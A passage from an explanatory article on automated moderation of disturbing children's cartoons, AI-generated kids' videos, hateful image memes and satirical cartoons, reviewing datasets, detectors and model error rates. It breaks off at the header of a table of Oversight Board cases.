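The classifier used the title, tags, thumbnail and statistics such as the number of likes, but not the video itself. Its accuracy was 64.0%, compared with 63.6% using the thumbnail alone. The researchers then combined the disturbing and restricted videos into one group and the suitable and irrelevant videos into another, which raised accuracy to 84.3%. Labeling every video appropriate would have scored 71.9%. After the merge, the classifier no longer had to distinguish explicit videos for adults from those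 disguised as videos for toddlers.

To estimate how often children come across such videos, the researchers simulated a toddler clicking at random. The program ran 100 times for each search phrase, each time opening one of the first ten results and then following random recommendations for ten steps. The classifier flagged at least one video in 3.5% of the runs that began with Elsagate phrases with their inappropriate words removed, and in 1.3% of the runs that began with other children's phrases.

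The real risk may have been much higher. The researchers reviewed all 338 flagged videos and found that 84.6% (about 286) were disturbing. They also reviewed 300 of the 176,619 videos that the classifier had passed, and 1.6% (about five) were disturbing. If that share holds for all the passed videos, the classifier missed about 2,800 disturbing videos, ten times as many as it found. If each step carried a 1.6% risk, about 15% of ten-step runs would include a disturbing video. These estimates are weak, though, because they rest on about five videos, and real children don't click at random.

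Ishikawa and colleagues analysed the videos themselves, using one frame per second and the movement between frames. Their collection contains 1,396 Elsagate videos and 1,898 ordinary cartoons. They gathered the test videos seven months after the training videos, to check whether the detectors would work on new material. On the test videos, the accuracy of their best network, NASNet, fell from 95.3% to 92.6%, while SqueezeNet's fell from 96.1% to 62.0%.

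The 92.6% is hard to interpret because the videos were labelled by channel. Videos from channels that Reddit users had reported counted as Elsagate, and videos from official channels such as Cartoon Network's counted as harmless. A neural network could therefore do well by recognizing low-budget animation instead of disturbing events. The errors fit this explanation. Most of the misclassified videos were nursery or counting rhymes, which appeared in both groups, and some harmless cartoons had colours or movements that resembled those in Elsagate videos.

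A later dataset suggests how unreliable such labels can be. For *Malicious or Benign?*, Khan, Qaisar and colleagues (2023) took 1,281 ten-second clips from channels they had found with searches such as "scary peppa", and 594 from channels they considered safe. Annotators judged each clip separately and marked only 519 of the 1,875 as malicious. Even if all 519 came from the suspicious channels, most of the clips from those channels were not marked malicious. The best of three detectors classified 77.9% of the test clips correctly, while calling every clip benign would have been correct for 67% of the labelled collection.

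### Judging the audience

Better recognition of drawings would not necessarily have prevented these mistakes. Khan and colleagues mention that YouTube marked a horror video as "made for kids" even though its creator had said it was inappropriate for them. Any system that treats cartoon style as a sign of a young audience can make this error, although the sign is often right. *Detecting Content Rating Violations in Android Applications* (2025), a study of age ratings for phone apps, found that style helps to identify an app's target audience because children's apps tend to have cartoon effects and glittery textures.

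A list of violent acts is not enough to identify disturbing cartoons, because slapstick contains many of the same acts. Papadamou and colleagues counted Tom hitting Jerry as suitable. Among their ordinary children's videos, every one whose thumbnail Google's image-analysis software had marked as violent was suitable. Khan and colleagues instead counted a clip as benign only if annotators found no features such as hitting, smashing or loud noise. By that standard, much of *Tom and Jerry* is malicious. The story helps to distinguish slapstick from disturbing violence, because a slapstick victim usually recovers by the next scene, whereas a disturbing video may dwell on the screaming.

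A cartoon that prepares children for a vaccination has to show a needle. Papadamou and colleagues give injections as an example of a scary scene, but a program that detected such scenes by looking only for needles would also flag the vaccination cartoon. The sequence of events is better evidence. In a medical cartoon, a doctor might explain the injection, give it and praise the child, while in an Elsagate video Spider-Man might chase Elsa with a syringe for no reason. A thumbnail or a ten-second clip may show only the needle and leave out what happens before and after.

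The sequence helps less with adult animation, because a violent comedy contains the same events whether its creator posts it for adults or somebody else reposts it as "learn colours with Peppa". The evidence has to come from context, such as the title, the channel's other videos, any age limit the uploader chose and what people watch before and after the video. An age limit is enough if the channel openly addresses adults, but removal is easier to justify if the uploader has given the video a title aimed at toddlers.

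Uploaders can fake some of this evidence, particularly titles and tags. A channel's history is harder to fake, and *YouTubers Not madeForKids* (2022) describes a method for detecting channels that share disturbing videos. But Khan and colleagues object that the method treats every video on a channel as disturbing once it finds one that is. A platform could use the channel's history to decide which videos to check first, and still judge each video separately.

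Researchers can test for audience errors only if they label the audience separately from the content. *Catching Dark Signals in Algorithms* (2025) labels whether a video addresses children separately from whether it is problematic or distressing. It covers short videos that YouTube, Instagram and TikTok recommended to 396 test profiles in 2023.

### Cartoons made with AI

Generative AI has made children's cartoons much cheaper to produce. In May 2026 the Chinese newspaper *Science and Technology Daily* described a road-safety cartoon in which a child crosses the street, turns into a balloon and floats away. The account that posted it opened in April 2025 and had since posted more than 4,000 videos, about ten a day.

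Some of these videos could get a child hurt. Sullivan (2026), in *AI 'Slop' Is Flooding Children's Media*, investigated AI cartoons that show unsafe behaviour, and YouTube closed seven channels in response. Gadget Review's *Investigation Finds AI YouTube Videos Teaching Children Unsafe and Toxic Behaviors* mentions cartoon children eating whole grapes, which can choke a toddler, and honey, which can give a baby botulism. Such a video need not show anyone bleeding or screaming, so a violence detector would probably pass it.

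The available figures don't show how much of this material children watch, because none of them is specific to children. Kapwing, a video-editing company, opened a new YouTube account and found that 104 of the first 500 recommended videos were "AI slop", meaning low-quality, mass-produced AI content. This is the source of a widely quoted figure of 20%, which Daily Dot's *Make it stop* wrongly presents as the share of all YouTube videos. In a separate survey of 15,000 popular channels, Kapwing classed 278, or just under 2%, as AI slop, though these had 63 billion views between them. *TikTok Shows 3x More AI Slop Than YouTube, Report Finds* (Southern, 2026) reports that a later Kapwing test put the share at 59% on TikTok.

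The New York Times reviewed more than 1,000 videos that YouTube recommended to young children and found that the algorithm promoted bizarre AI-generated ones, including one of a horse hatching from an egg (reprinted in The Star as *How AI-generated videos are distorting your child's YouTube feed*, 2026). *Slop for Kids* (Goes Mintz and Bozzi, 2026) found that most AI-generated children's videos on YouTube attracted few views, with some exceptions. It also found that it is hard to say which videos count as AI-generated, because many creators use AI for only part of the work. The two findings about promotion and views are compatible, since a few heavily promoted videos can account for most of the viewing.

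### Testing current models on AI cartoons

Recent vision-language models still have difficulty identifying what is wrong with these videos. For *Child-Oriented AIGC Video Risk Reviewing*, Mi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 605 videos with both AI-related and child-related tags from TikTok, YouTube and the Chinese platform RedNote. Three annotators marked each video for 26 possible risks to preschool children, from imitation of dangerous behaviour to distorted bodies. Gemini-3-Flash, the best model tested, had an F1 score of 0.50 on the 26 risks and 0.75 when the researchers grouped them into six broader categories.

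Mi and colleagues also built a system in which one program generates questions about a video, a second answers them from 64 frames, and a third checks whether the answers are sufficient. This raised the F1 score of a small open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, from 0.24 to 0.45. The system missed a problem that appeared too briefly to show up properly in the 64 frames. It also flagged a harmless cartoon pig because it misclassified the pig's stiff movements as abnormal behaviour. The researchers attribute this false alarm to the questioning program's strong bias toward finding risks, which made the system more likely to flag stylized content than the model alone.

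The benchmark's definition of risk is very broad. Distorted bodies were among the most common problems, and one example is a two-headed cat that behaves like a person, which could also appear in a harmless fantasy cartoon. Mi and colleagues chose their videos by tag, so how common each risk is in the collection is weak evidence of how common it is on the platforms.

### Harmful videos, bad videos and legitimate animation

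A cartoon can be badly made without being dangerous. In *How Peppa Pig became a video nightmare for children*, the writer James Bridle distinguished knock-offs and deliberate provocations from a huge class of nonsensical videos that exist only to attract views. One recent AI cartoon names a state "Conmecticut", which teaches a spelling mistake, but another teaches "green means right" at traffic lights, which could confuse a child about crossing a road. Rachel Franz of Fairplay, an American children's advocacy group, argues that even harmless-looking nonsense matters because preschoolers are still learning how balls roll and how animals are born. Her concern is reasonable when children watch hours of such videos, but it is a weak reason to remove any particular one.

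YouTube's main policy on mass-produced videos addresses how people make them more than what they show. *YouTube explains its AI slop policy* (McClure, 2026) reports that the company allows AI-generated videos under certain rules. In July 2025 YouTube renamed its policy on repetitious content "inauthentic content" and widened enforcement, and in January 2026 it closed 16 AI channels with 4.7 billion views, according to the Taiwanese outlet Sun Media (2026). A rule against mass production would not cover a single carefully made video that frightens toddlers, but it might cover a harmless series of nursery rhymes, because songs for toddlers are supposed to be repetitive.

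Constantin (2026) reports in *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators* that some creators who don't use AI say YouTube's campaign against AI slop penalizes them too. These creators make videos without showing their faces, as most animators do. After the changes of 2017, a YouTube executive reassured worried family creators in an open letter, *Dear YouTube family creator community* (Ducard, 2017).

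Even an accurate detector would remove many legitimate cartoons if used alone. Suppose a platform hosts 100,000 children's cartoons and 1% of them are disturbing, about the share that Papadamou and colleagues' classifier flagged among Elsagate-related videos. A detector that correctly classified 92.6% of the disturbing cartoons and 92.6% of the legitimate ones, in line with Ishikawa and colleagues' overall result, would catch 926 disturbing cartoons and wrongly flag 7,326 legitimate ones, so almost nine in ten flags would be mistakes. This problem did not show up in Ishikawa and colleagues' test because 46% of the test videos were Elsagate.

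Ishikawa and colleagues consider it less harmful to block an ordinary cartoon than to show a child a disturbing one. That is reasonable if blocking only keeps the cartoon out of a children's app, where a toddler can watch something else. It is much less reasonable if the platform deletes the video or closes the channel. A platform could use a low threshold for blocking videos from YouTube Kids and a high one for deleting them. This would not protect children who watch ordinary YouTube. To protect them, the platform would also have to limit what it recommends after a children's video.

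Marking more cartoons as "made for kids" by default also carries risks. American privacy law bars personalized advertising on these videos, which Sun Media says cuts income by 50% to 80%. YouTube also turns off their comments. If the platform wrongly gives an adult animation this label, its creator loses income and the video becomes eligible for YouTube Kids.

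## Memes whose harm lies in picture and caption together

In many hateful memes, neither the picture nor the caption breaks a rule on its own, and the insult appears only when someone reads them together. A picture filter and a text filter can both work correctly on such a meme and still let it through. Software built to catch these memes can also wrongly flag a harmless joke because it shares a picture or a phrase with a hateful one.

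An image meme usually combines a template, which is a picture that many people reuse, with text that each person changes. *A Template Is All You Meme* (2023) distinguishes the base template from an instance, which someone has customized with text or added images. A template often has a meaning of its own. In "Mocking SpongeBob", people ridicule someone else's words by putting them next to a picture of a cartoon sponge, so the person posting the meme usually disagrees with its caption.

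Not every meme fits this definition. *A Template Is All You Meme* classes 30% of the memes in MultiOFF, a collection about a US election, as customized instances and 10% as bare or distorted templates. Another 21% use several templates or clearly refer to one, and 38% seem unrelated to the template that software had matched them with. *Beyond Meme Templates* (Hazman, 2025) found that standard similarity measures match memes with a shared template very well but do poorly on memes that reuse only some visual elements.

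Templates also complicate hash matching, because two memes made from the same template can look so alike that their hashes match, even if one caption is hateful and the other is about homework.

### How two harmless parts form an insult

Kiela, Firooz and colleagues (2020), in *The Hateful Memes Challenge*, give the example of the caption "love the way you smell today", which is a compliment over a picture of roses but an insult over a picture of a skunk. The skunk picture isn't offensive by itself either, since the caption "skunks have a very particular smell" would make the meme a statement of fact.

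The simplest way to combine two filters is to score the picture and the caption separately and add the scores. This can work for the skunk meme if the skunk and the compliment each get a moderately high score, so that only their sum passes the threshold. But the method fails when the detector must also handle other memes, such as a picture of a snail with the caption "thanks for getting here so fast".

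| | "Love the way you smell today" | "Thanks for getting here so fast" |
|---|---|---|
| Skunk | Insult | No insult |
| Snail | No insult | Insult |

The two insults use each picture once and each caption once, and so do the two harmless memes. The insults' scores therefore add up to the same total as the harmless memes' scores, whatever numbers the filters assign. If both insults score above the threshold, their total is more than twice the threshold, so at least one harmless meme must also score above it. At any threshold, then, the detector will miss an insult or flag a harmless meme.

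A joint model can avoid it because its score includes a part that depends on the combination:

score = picture part + caption part + combination part

The combination part can be high for the skunk with "smell" and for the snail with "fast", and low for the other two pairs. Many joint models are transformers, a kind of neural network, that treat regions of the picture and words of the caption as one sequence. At each step, the network updates the numbers for each item using the numbers for the others. The numbers for "smell" then depend on whether the picture contains a skunk or roses, and a final layer turns the result into a verdict. This design lets a joint model learn such combinations, but the model can still rely mostly on the caption if captions predict the labels well enough in training.

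### The Hateful Memes Challenge

In May 2020, Meta AI (2020), then called Facebook AI, announced a competition to detect hateful memes, with $100,000 in prizes. Under the dataset's strict definition, a meme is hateful if it attacks people, directly or indirectly, because of characteristics such as ethnicity, religion, sex or disability. Attacks include dehumanizing comparisons, statements of inferiority and calls for exclusion. Mocking a hate crime also counts as hateful.

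Kiela and colleagues started with more than a million images from public social media groups in the United States. Removing duplicates and images that weren't memes left 162,000. Annotators kept only English memes and discarded any with slurs, nudity, calls to violence or certain other prohibited material, which left about 46,000. They then looked for a Getty Images stock photograph that would preserve each meme's meaning and rebuilt the meme on it, so that researchers could legally share the pictures. Other annotators rated the rebuilt memes for hatefulness.

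For each hateful meme, the annotators tried to make benign confounders, which are harmless memes made by changing only the picture or only the text. For example, they might replace a picture of a skunk with one of roses. A detector that reads only the caption has to classify the hateful meme and the version with a new picture the same way, so it gets one of them wrong. Confounders therefore test for false alarms as directly as for misses. The work took an average of 27 minutes for each of the 10,000 finished memes.

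Half the memes in the test set are hateful. In 80% of those, the annotators could remove the hate by changing either the picture or the text. The other 20% are hateful because of one part alone, nearly always the text. The harmless half is 80% confounders and 20% ordinary memes. The table gives results for people and for some of the detectors that Kiela and colleagues tested.

| Detector | Accuracy | AUROC |
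|---|---|---|
| Picture only | 52.7% | 0.537 |
| Caption only | 62.8% | 0.690 |
| Average of a picture score and a caption score | 63.2% | 0.693 |
| Best joint model (Visual BERT) | 69.5% | 0.754 |
| People | 84.7% | – |

Averaging the separate scores for picture and caption was barely better than ignoring the picture, as the skunk and snail example suggests. Joint models did better, but still much worse than people. A separate group of trained annotators set the human figure, which isn't an upper limit on accuracy. Some labels are open to dispute, since the annotators who rated the memes reached a kappa of only 0.68.

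The competition used a new, harder test set. According to *A Multimodal Framework for the Detection of Hateful Memes* (2020), the organizers added confounders chosen because Visual BERT misclassified them. The winner, Ron Zhu, reached an AUROC of 0.845 and an accuracy of 73.2%. According to Meta AI, the winners' methods included using external knowledge, such as labels from public object-detection software. *Detecting Hate Speech in Memes Using Multimodal Deep Learning Approaches* (2020) describes the entry that placed third among 3,173 participants and reports that it was still noticeably less accurate than people.

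### Three objections to the dataset

Early research on hateful memes relied heavily on this dataset, although its memes are reconstructions. *Memes in the Wild* (Kirk, Jun and colleagues, 2021) compared them with memes collected from Pinterest and found two important differences. The dataset supplies each caption as clean text, whereas a platform has to extract it from the picture with software that makes mistakes. Real memes also come in more formats, including screenshots of conversations and text on a plain background.

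The selection of memes affects the error rates too. Discarding memes with slurs removed many of the easiest hateful ones, so a detector may miss a larger share of hateful memes in the test than on a platform. Most of the harmless test memes are near-copies of hateful ones, so the detector may also raise more false alarms in the test than on ordinary jokes. The dataset tests whether a detector can combine a picture with a caption, but it doesn't reliably estimate either error rate in everyday use.

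The definition of hate is also narrow. It excludes attacks on individuals that don't concern a protected characteristic, and attacks on groups that perpetrate hate, such as terrorist organizations. These exceptions are sensible for a rule against hate speech, but a detector trained on the labels learns to allow a meme that bullies a classmate over a haircut. A platform that also bans bullying would need another detector to catch it.

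The third objection is that models can score well through shortcuts, such as treating a politician's name as a sign of harm. Confounders make shortcuts less useful within the challenge, but other meme datasets lack them. *Small Cues, Big Consequences* (Sharma and Patil, 2026) reports results on HarMeme, a collection of 3,544 memes about COVID-19. BERT, a language model given only the captions, reached 75.8% accuracy after training. Many of the captions may be harmful on their own, but certain words may also just happen to be common in the harmful group.

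If a detector relies on such patterns, it should do much worse on memes from another source. In *Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm*, Saha, Suresh and colleagues (2026) tested this with ProCap, an earlier meme detector. After training on HarMeme, ProCap had a macro-F1 score (the average of the F1 scores for harmful and harmless memes) of 0.808 on other HarMeme memes, 0.498 on political memes and 0.473 on the Hateful Memes dataset.

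Shortcuts may not explain the whole drop, because the datasets define harm differently. In HarMeme, a false claim about vaccines can count as harmful even if it attacks no protected group. Sharma and Patil reduced this problem by using two datasets labelled for hate. Their detector, MemePIVOT, reached 76.9% accuracy on PrideMM, a set of memes about LGBTQ+ topics, but only 61.1% when they trained it on PrideMM and tested it on Hateful Memes. Most of that difference could still come from the change of subject.

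### Separating rude memes from intolerant ones

A single label for hate can also mix up how rude a meme is with what it claims. In *Beyond Hate*, Herrmann, Eder and colleagues (2026) relabelled 2,030 memes from the Hateful Memes dataset separately for incivility and intolerance. Incivility is a rude, disrespectful or dismissive tone, as in "Only an idiot puts pineapple on pizza", which is not intolerant. Intolerance is content that threatens democracy and pluralism, for example through prejudice, segregation or stereotypes used to disqualify a group. It can be expressed politely, as in "People from that village are happiest doing simple work".

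| | Tolerant | Intolerant |
|---|---|---|
| Civil | 50% | 6% |
| Uncivil | 13% | 31% |

Rudeness and intolerance often occur together, but 19% of the memes have only one of them. A filter that reacts mainly to rude language would wrongly flag the 13% that are rude but tolerant and miss the 6% that are polite but intolerant.

The original hate label matches the intolerance label for 89% of the memes and the incivility label for 80%, so it mostly reflects content. But it marks as hateful only 35% of the 63 politically intolerant memes, which attack the legitimacy of political opponents, compared with more than 90% of the memes that annotators considered racist or intolerant of a religion or gender. A high score on the dataset is therefore weak evidence of how well a detector handles a meme calling for the elimination of a rival party's politicians.

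Herrmann and colleagues also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1 without giving it any special training. It identified hateful memes with 80% accuracy, intolerant ones with 81% and uncivil ones with 74%. It missed 17% of the hateful memes and wrongly flagged 22% of the others as hateful. For intolerance, it missed 16% and wrongly flagged 21%.

After training on the hate labels, two smaller open models missed most of the hateful memes but wrongly flagged few of the others. LLaVA-1.6 missed 75% and wrongly flagged 1%, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B missed 58% and wrongly flagged 4%. When the models were trained and tested on intolerance instead, LLaVA's misses fell to 52% and Qwen's to 36%, but false alarms rose to 9% for both. Training on all the labels together gave the best overall accuracy, 82% for Qwen on hate.

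Herrmann and colleagues prefer the more balanced errors, but a platform may not, because harmless memes usually far outnumber hateful ones. Suppose 100 of 10,000 memes are hateful. At the measured rates, GPT-5.1 would catch 83 of them and wrongly flag 2,178 harmless memes. Qwen trained on the hate labels would catch 42 and wrongly flag 396. Both false alarm figures are probably too high for ordinary memes, for the reasons given above. But if a platform automatically deleted what GPT-5.1 flagged, at anything like this false alarm rate it would remove far more harmless memes than hateful ones. The flags would be more useful for choosing which memes people review.

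### How current models perform

In September 2026, Sharma and Patil published a test of four general models on HarMeme's 354 test memes. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with an accuracy of 78.8% and an AUROC of 0.78. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was 69.5% accurate, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 68.4% and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 61.8%. Newer models have come out since, so these figures do not show the best that general models can do now.

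Accuracy is easy to overrate on this test set. According to *Improving Hateful Meme Detection through Retrieval-Guided Contrastive Learning* (2023), it has 230 harmless memes and 124 harmful ones, so a program that called every meme harmless would score 65.0%. Kimi scored lower than that, and GPT-5.5 and Gemini scored only slightly higher.

The published figures are enough to work out how many harmful memes most of the models missed and how many harmless ones they flagged. Sharma and Patil told the models to answer only 1 for harmful or 0 for harmless. With only two possible answers, AUROC equals the average of the share of harmful memes caught and the share of harmless memes correctly labeled harmless. For three of the models, only one pair of error counts fits both the accuracy and the AUROC.

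| Model | Harmful memes missed (of 124) | Harmless memes flagged (of 230) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 32 (26%) | 43 (19%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 85 (69%) | 23 (10%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 93 (75%) | 19 (8%) |

Claude's lead comes entirely from catching more harmful memes, since it raised about twice as many false alarms as the other two. A platform that deletes memes automatically might reasonably prefer GPT-5.5, despite its lower accuracy.

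The many misses by GPT-5.5 and Gemini may reflect a higher threshold for harm rather than a failure to interpret the memes. HarMeme originally labelled memes as very harmful, partially harmful or harmless, and researchers usually merge the first two groups. The prompt defined harm in one vague sentence, as content that causes harm or could do so. A model may have correctly interpreted a "partially harmful" joke about a politician but classified it as harmless.

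MemePIVOT, which Sharma and Patil trained on HarMeme, reached 88.0% accuracy. Part of its advantage is that it could learn from the training memes what HarMeme's annotators counted as harmful. Its AUROC of 0.93 is not comparable with Claude's 0.78, because MemePIVOT gives each meme a graded score instead of a 0 or 1.

Scores from different studies are hard to compare. Saha and colleagues report a macro-F1 score of 0.717 for GPT-5.5 on Hateful Memes, while another study reports 80% accuracy for the older GPT-5.1 on the same dataset. The two studies used different prompts, measures and selections of memes, so differences of this size are weak evidence that one model is better than another.

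Specialized detectors for other languages also miss hateful memes and wrongly flag non-hateful ones. *SZED at ArGuard Shared Tasks* (2026) describes a detector for Arabic memes that missed 44 of 148 hateful memes (30%) and flagged 59 of 352 non-hateful ones (17%).

### Reading the image, knowing the reference and inferring the target

A model can misclassify a meme because it fails to recognize what is in the picture, lacks background knowledge about what the picture or caption refers to, or fails to infer whom the two together attack. Each of these problems can cause both misses and false alarms. Better image recognition helps with the first and background knowledge with the second, while the third requires better reasoning about how the picture and caption combine.

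Small details can decide how a meme should be read. One meme in Sharma and Patil's collection has the caption "shoot them" over a picture of children holding video game controllers. A model that overlooks the controllers would probably raise a false alarm. Another meme is labelled "harmful" because somebody edited Donald Trump's eyes to be solid white. A model that misses the edit would get the label wrong, though many people would call the picture ordinary political caricature. Software also misreads captions in Kirk and colleagues' Pinterest memes.

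Missing knowledge matters most for memes that mention historical events, public figures or television shows. A model that doesn't recognize a photograph of a massacre site may mistake a cruel joke about the victims for a travel picture. A model can also raise a false alarm if it hasn't learned that a group named in a meme is a terrorist organization, because the challenge's definition permits attacks on such groups. Sharma and Patil acknowledge that MemePIVOT can recognize only the slang and symbols that CLIP, the model it uses to read pictures and text, learned in its own training.

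To study reasoning separately from knowledge, Saha and colleagues built MuPHI, a set of 1,630 memes that can be understood without specialist background. They started with pairs of picture descriptions and captions that are harmless on their own but harmful together. They made the pictures with an image generator, then added the text. They made harmless counterparts by putting a different caption on the same picture.

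Another AI model then scored the explanations of six open models against reference explanations that people had checked. At least 87.5% of the explanations described the picture adequately, and the same was true of the text. But only 52% to 76%, depending on the model and prompt, adequately explained why the combination was harmful. One meme shows a machine printing $100 bills under the caption "look like a million bucks". The model described both correctly but called the meme harmless, although it was labelled as a harmful reference to counterfeiting. This example is less convincing than the overall result, because many people would also see the meme as a harmless pun.

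The open models also raised many false alarms on MuPHI. Saha and colleagues say that only GPT-5.5 recognized harmless pairs reliably. It had a macro-F1 score of 0.811 with a simple prompt, while the six open models scored between 0.459 and 0.673 with the same prompt. Telling the open models to describe the picture and text separately before judging the combination raised their scores by an average of 0.175. On Hateful Memes, the same instruction helped three of the six and hurt the other three.

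A more direct test of whether a model combines picture and caption is to change one of them so that the meme is no longer harmful, which should change the model's verdict. In almost all settings, the models changed their verdicts on fewer than half the pairs of original and altered memes. They judged both memes in a pair correctly at most 35% of the time on MuPHI and 25% on Hateful Memes. The 35% figure presumably describes the open models, because GPT-5.5's overall score on MuPHI is too high to be consistent with it.

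Taking irony literally would also be a failure of inference. A model can correctly identify the skunk in a meme captioned "love the way you smell today" and still miss the insult because it classifies the caption as a sincere compliment.

A model can correctly flag a meme as harmful but get the details of the attack wrong. *HarmTrace* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) asked models to name the kind of target a harmful meme attacks and the specific person or group, and to mark where the text and picture refer to it. The best general model got the verdict and all of these details right for only 47.95% of harmful memes. Some of the failures may be minor, since a badly placed box around a face is enough to make an answer wrong. But a moderator who has to explain a removal needs to know whom the meme attacks. The score covers only harmful memes, so it doesn't measure how often a model invents a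 target for a harmless one.

Most published error counts can't be divided among these three causes. The Arabic detector's 44 misses, for example, could come from misread text, unfamiliar references or poor inference. A researcher could find out which by giving the model an accurate description of the picture, then the background needed to understand the meme's references, and checking after each step whether the verdict changes.

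### Training a model to explain before it judges

Having a model write an explanation before its verdict is meant to improve its inference about targets. Mei, Sun and colleagues (2025), who call this approach explain-then-detect in *ExPO-HM*, found that simple versions did no better than training a model to answer directly, and often did worse. The explanations frequently named the wrong target or the wrong rule. Rewarding only the final yes or no did little to correct them, because a model can reach the right answer with a bad explanation.

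ExPO-HM imitates how companies train human moderators. First, the model learns from a policy manual that describes the types of attack and the groups they target. It then practises writing several explanations and answers for each meme, and a program rewards the answers that match the labels. For the first half of this practice, the model names details such as the type of attack or the target. In the second half, it also starts to practise deciding whether memes are hateful.

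A further reward depends on how certain the model is after writing its explanation. If it gives one of two answers with probability p, its uncertainty is:

H = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

H measures the model's uncertainty, from 0 when it is certain to about 0.69 when it is evenly divided. A correct answer earns the full bonus when H is at most 0.1 (at least about 98% sure) and no bonus when H is 0.5 or more (at most about 80% sure). A wrong answer brings a penalty if the model is very sure and a bonus if it is unsure. The aim is to make the model confident only when its explanation supports the right answer.

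The table gives F1 scores on Hateful Memes for Qwen2.5-VL-7B after three kinds of training.

| Training | Hateful or not | Type of attack | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answers | 0.750 | 0.647 | 0.711 |
| Explanation first, standard rewards | 0.745 | 0.612 | 0.645 |
| ExPO-HM | 0.811 | 0.756 | 0.772 |

ExPO-HM improves most at identifying the type of attack. It is only slightly better at judging whether a meme is hateful than the best earlier system that answers directly, which scored 0.802. Its main advantage is therefore the extra information it gives moderators. People rated its explanations 2.2 out of 4 for helpfulness, compared with 1.6 for the version with standard rewards, so the explanations still have much room to improve. The F1 scores don't separate misses from false alarms.

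Saha and colleagues' method, CHIL, rewards a model's reasoning, using another AI model to check whether its explanation connects evidence from the picture with evidence from the text. When they trained three models on datasets other than Hateful Memes, CHIL improved results on unfamiliar datasets in all 27 comparisons, by an average of 2.5 points of macro-F1. When they trained the models on Hateful Memes, CHIL made results worse in seven of nine comparisons. The researchers suggest that inconsistent labels in that dataset may be the cause, since a model trained to justify its labels will also learn to justify the wrong ones.

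### Learning the background first

Better reasoning doesn't help if the model lacks knowledge of the event in a meme. In *Learn Before You Judge*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore teach the model background knowledge before detection. They also argue that learning to explain and learning to judge interfere with each other when a model does both at once.

Their method, ProKDA, has three stages. For each training meme, software looks up one or two relevant topics on Wikipedia and writes notes on what the text means, what the picture means and what they mean together. The model first learns to produce these notes, then to give a simple verdict. In the last stage, it trains further on the training memes for which its output was least certain, learning to choose the correct label over the opposite one.

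With the small model Qwen2.5-VL-3B, ProKDA reached 80.2% accuracy on Hateful Memes, compared with 72.2% for training on direct answers and 67.0% for training on explanations and labels together. Practice with correct and opposite labels but without the knowledge stage reached 71.6%, which suggests that the knowledge stage contributed much of the gain.

The gain was much smaller on other datasets. ProKDA improved on direct training by 1.2 points on MAMI, a set of memes about women, and by 1.4 points on PrideMM. On the same small model, ProKDA's macro-F1 score was higher than ExPO-HM's on Hateful Memes (0.802 versus 0.747), lower on MAMI (0.781 versus 0.807) and almost the same on PrideMM. Perhaps Hateful Memes contains more references that Wikipedia explains. Wikipedia is also less likely to cover a joke that started last week, and a model that learned its knowledge in training would need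 an update to recognize it.

*MemeLogos* (Gu, Hou and colleagues, 2026) stores knowledge outside the model. It turns 4,477 labelled memes into 2,541 general rules about how memes do or do not cause harm. The model first interprets a new meme without the rules, so that irrelevant ones don't mislead it. It then looks up similar rules for both harmful and harmless memes and compares them before deciding. A platform could in principle add a rule for a new kind of meme without retraining the model.

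The way MemeLogos selects rules may favour false alarms. It keeps a rule about harmless memes only if at least three examples support it, but keeps a rule about harmful memes even if only one does. Gu and colleagues do this to preserve rare kinds of harm. This can exclude rules about rare kinds of harmless joke, so an unusual but innocent meme may match only a rule about harmful memes.

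## Satire and political cartoons

Satire uses irony, exaggeration, mockery or absurdity to criticize people, behaviour or opinions, usually on political, religious or social subjects. Facebook gave roughly this definition in a 2020 civil rights audit, according to the Oversight Board's 2021 decision *"Two buttons" meme*. To moderate a satirical picture correctly, a person or program has to identify its stance, such as whether it mocks or endorses what it shows. This is difficult because satirists often draw or write out views they reject.

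Parody imitates a well-known work or style and can be satirical or merely playful. A film poster with two politicians' faces pasted in is both parody and satire, while the same poster with a friend's face, made for a birthday, is only parody. A news report may show a militant group's flag to tell readers what happened, without ridiculing anyone. Hate presented as a joke uses the techniques of satire to demean people for their ethnicity, religion or another protected characteristic. One such video, an edited Disney cartoon of the Pied Piper, shows ethnic Serbs as rats. A moderator who recognized only that the video was a parody could easily mistake it for legitimate satire.

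### Why praise and condemnation look alike

A cartoonist who condemns an armed group has to show which group it is and what it does, usually by drawing its uniform, flag or name next to a weapon or a victim. A supporter of the group would draw much the same things. The Oversight Board's *Cartoon Showing Taliban Oppression Against Women* concerns a drawing by a professional cartoonist from the Netherlands. Three Taliban men sit on a car crusher above a group of distressed women, and one of the men presses a button to lower it. A meter in the background is labelled "oppress-o-meter". If the label read "justice-o-meter" and the women looked like villains, the cartoon would praise the Taliban, although most of the drawing would be the same.

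A detector that looks only for such marks can identify a cartoon's subject but learns very little about its stance. Bayes' rule shows why:

odds of endorsement after seeing a mark = odds before × (share of endorsing cartoons with the mark ÷ share of condemning cartoons with the mark)

Suppose a Taliban fighter appears in 95% of the cartoons that praise the Taliban and 90% of those that condemn them. Seeing a fighter then raises the odds that a cartoon is praising the Taliban by only about 6%. If condemning cartoons are also nine times as common, a filter that deletes every cartoon showing a fighter will remove between eight and nine condemning cartoons for each praising one.

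Reading the text in a cartoon helps only if the detector also works out how the parts fit together. The Oversight Board's *Cartoons About College Protests* (2024) describes two drawings posted during the American campus protests over the war in Gaza. In one, an armed figure with "Hamas" on a headband promises to kill Jewish people until Israel is "wiped off the map", and a figure in a "college" T-shirt responds, "It's obvious they just want to live in peace." Read separately, the first speech bubble is a threat and the second is sympathy for Hamas, but together they ridicule students for ignoring what Hamas tells them.

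In the other drawing, a son who looks like Adolf Hitler sits at the family table in a shirt declaring love for Hamas, while his father worries about how college has changed him. A program could identify Hitler, Hamas and the heart on the shirt and still mistake the cartoon for an endorsement.

A good test of a vision-language model would use pairs of cartoons that are nearly identical but take opposite stances, like the benign confounders in the Hateful Memes dataset. The models that Saha and colleagues tested on ordinary memes usually classified a harmful meme the same way after an edit had made it harmless. Satire may be even harder to classify, because the harmless version can contain the same threat as the harmful one.

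### The Oversight Board's cases

Many of the best-documented mistakes about satire come from Oversight Board cases. The Board issues a full ruling in some cases and, in others, publishes a "summary decision" after Meta is asked about a post, admits an error and reverses its decision.

| Image | Meta's first decision | Rule at issue | Who or what decided | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
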